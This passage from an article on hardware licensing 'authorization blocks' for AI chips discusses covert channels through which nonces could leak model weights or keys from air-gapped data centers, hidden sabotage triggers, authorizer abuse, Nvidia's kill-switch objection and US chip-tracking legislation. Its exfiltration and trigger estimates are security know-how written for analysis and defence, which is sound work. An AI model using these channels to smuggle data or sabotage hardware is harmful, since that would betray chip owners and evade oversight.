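A large outage could also overwhelm the authorizer. Suppose it had just enough signing capacity to renew a million chips, each with 1,000 blocks, twice a day. Restarting the fleet would then take 12 hours, even if the authorizer did nothing else. To restart it faster, the authorizer would need ample spare capacity or would have to sign one list of nonces per chip.

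### What could leave with the nonces

Petrie acknowledges that about 10 kilobytes of outgoing nonces may raise concerns about leaks, especially in air-gapped data centers, which have no outside network connection. A nonce should look like random bits, as well-encrypted data does, so no statistical test could detect a corrupted block that sent encrypted stolen data in place of its nonce.

If each chip leaked 10 kilobytes per renewal and renewed twice a day, 16,000 chips could leak 320 megabytes a day. Leaking a terabyte of model weights would then take eight and a half years. With 10,000 blocks per chip, the nonces would total 160 kilobytes per renewal, and leaking the terabyte would take about six and a half months. Small secrets are more exposed, since a 256-bit encryption key fits in two nonces. Renewing weekly instead of twice a day would cut the leak rate to a fourteenth but make the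 off-switch slower.

Petrie treats everything outside the blocks as untrusted, so corrupted circuitry elsewhere on the chip can't forge a license. This doesn't protect the owner here, because the controller that collects the nonces could still replace them with something else. The owner can require messages of a fixed length and format, but can't tell whether they contain the real nonces.

Blocks that count licenses avoid the problem, because their nonces are predictable and the owner can check every bit. But predictable nonces also make it possible to stockpile licenses.

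If nonces are random, designers could let the owner disguise them. The owner would choose a secret random number, combine it with the nonce using a hash function, and send only the result. The authorizer would learn nothing useful about the original nonce. When the license came back, the owner would give the block the secret number so that the block could repeat the calculation. With a 256-bit result, the owner couldn't feasibly find a number that made an old license fit a new nonce. However, every block would need a hash circuit, and Petrie's size estimate leaves little room for one.

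A license could also carry hidden information into the chip. Its ECDSA signature contains a value that depends on a random choice by the signer, who could use that choice to hide a few bits. An air-gapped chip that takes licenses therefore regularly receives messages that its owner can't fully inspect.

### A hidden trigger

Someone who corrupts the design or the factory could then use such a message to stop the chip. This requires far less alteration than a backdoor that unlocks the chip, because one corrupted block may be enough. It is also harder to find. Auditors who closely examined 100 of a chip's 10,000 blocks would have a good chance of noticing a change made to every block, but only a 1% chance of examining a single altered one.

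A corrupted authorization block could make the chip produce wrong results, because the block's essential logic handles the chip's numbers. These errors could do more harm than a halt, because an owner notices a stopped chip at once but might train a model for weeks on slightly wrong sums.

Owners can check for this with little extra computation. To test whether a matrix *C* is the product of *A* and *B*, they can pick a random list of numbers *x* and compare *A*(*Bx*) with *Cx*. For matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, this adds about 0.3% to the arithmetic. The check should run on a different kind of chip, and it would miss errors small enough to pass for ordinary rounding.

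### An authorizer that abuses its power

An authorizer could also withhold licenses for bad reasons, such as favoring its own country's companies or pressuring a foreign government. Licenses that last for days would give the victims time to protest, but not enough time to replace their chips.

Petrie's proposal that several parties approve each license would stop any one of them from issuing licenses alone. Owners fear a refusal to issue licenses, and their protection against that depends on the quorum, the number of parties that must approve. If five states all had to sign, any one of them could halt every chip. If any three were enough, three would have to refuse. With a quorum of two, four would have to refuse, but any two could license whatever they liked. A lower quorum therefore gives a state more protection against being cut off but makes it easier for others to cheat.

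The main block's nonces are anonymous, so a company that the authorizer refused to serve could send its requests through a friendly company, just as a smuggler could.

Some of Petrie's ideas for future versions would give the authorizer more ways to abuse its power. Licenses might allow only approved workloads or particular model weights, which would let the authorizer decide what a company computed as well as how much. The blocks might also keep a signed record of the computations they had allowed, which could reveal commercial secrets.

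### Nvidia's objection

Governments and companies already argue about whether such a switch should exist. In summer 2025, China's cyber regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip the company designed for the Chinese market. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) reports the regulator's statement that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could be tracked and shut down remotely. A reader commenting on the post asked whether this was technically possible.

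Nvidia responded in August with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in English and Chinese according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. Nvidia denies that its chips contain any such features and argues that none should. It calls them "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and a permanent flaw beyond the user's control. It also points out that hospitals use its processors in scanners and that air-traffic radar depends on them.

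NVIDIA's historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. Clipper encrypted users' messages, but the government kept access to the keys. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and NVIDIA argues that the mere existence of government access undermined users' trust.

Parts of this argument don't apply well to authorization blocks. Petrie has published the design, so the blocks would not be a secret backdoor. They can't decrypt anyone's data, and they don't rely on a shutdown command that a hacker might send. A policy that covered only data-center accelerators could leave out hospital scanners.

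Nvidia's objection to single points of failure is stronger. Putting thousands of blocks on a chip removes the single point of failure there, but the authorizer is still one, because its keys and staff control the whole fleet. The blocks that use AES come closest to the Clipper chip, because they require a central list of secrets. Nvidia is also right that hardwired blocks are permanent and beyond the user's control. It recommends optional software tools that customers control, but a thief would not install them.

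Supporters of chip controls mostly reply that the technology is practical. Reuters reported that Bill Foster, a US representative who once designed chips as a physicist, said Nvidia's products already contained much of what tracking would need, and that independent experts agreed. Foster originally planned a bill that would also have stopped chips from starting up without a proper export license, a legal permit to sell them abroad. That requirement is closer to an off-switch than tracking is, but evidence that a company can locate its chips doesn't show that it can build an off-switch that is safe for their owners.

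### Location checks in December 2026

The controls now reaching the market concern chips' location. Nvidia's software estimates a chip's location from network delay, according to The Decoder, and began as an option customers could install. A signal in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most about 1,000 kilometers away. An owner can add delay to make a chip seem farther away but can't make it seem closer, unless a closer machine can impersonate the chip.

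The software is no longer optional for everyone. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reported on December 1 that Nvidia would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI computing) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. The tool verifies the identity and location of Nvidia products for audits by the US Commerce Department. Two days later, Huang told a Senate committee in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that Nvidia had deployed the tool against smuggling but that no company could stop smuggling alone.

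Congress may require such checks through the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said "yeah, of course we can do this," though never in writing (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia did not respond to the magazine.

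The Act is now part of the annual defense bill, according to *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026). Congressional negotiators released the bill's text on December 8, and *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the House could vote on it that week.

In June, Huizenga (2026) proposed adding a detailed version of the chip provisions to the defense bill in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. The negotiators may have changed the wording since. Under the June text, the Commerce Department would have a year to require that exported data-center AI chips have a mechanism for verifying whether someone has illegally diverted them. Site inspections, regular declarations by a trusted American company, or location checks over a network would each count as such a mechanism.

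The June text deals with tampering mainly through reporting and study. The final rule could require companies to tell the department when they have evidence that someone has tried to disable, deceive or circumvent a mechanism. Within two years, the department would have to study ways of preventing tampering, including whether they would introduce new vulnerabilities. It would also have to estimate an attacker's cost of defeating these protections at scale. Nobody has published such an estimate for authorization blocks.

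The June text does not require an off-switch. It says that its provisions do not direct the department to demand mechanisms that could hinder a chip's operation, such as kill switches. The provisions also do not direct the department to require hardware changes for location checks. The department could require stronger mechanisms after its study, and the text doesn't expressly forbid an off-switch. But a company could meet the basic requirement using inspections or software alone, without putting authorization blocks in its chips.
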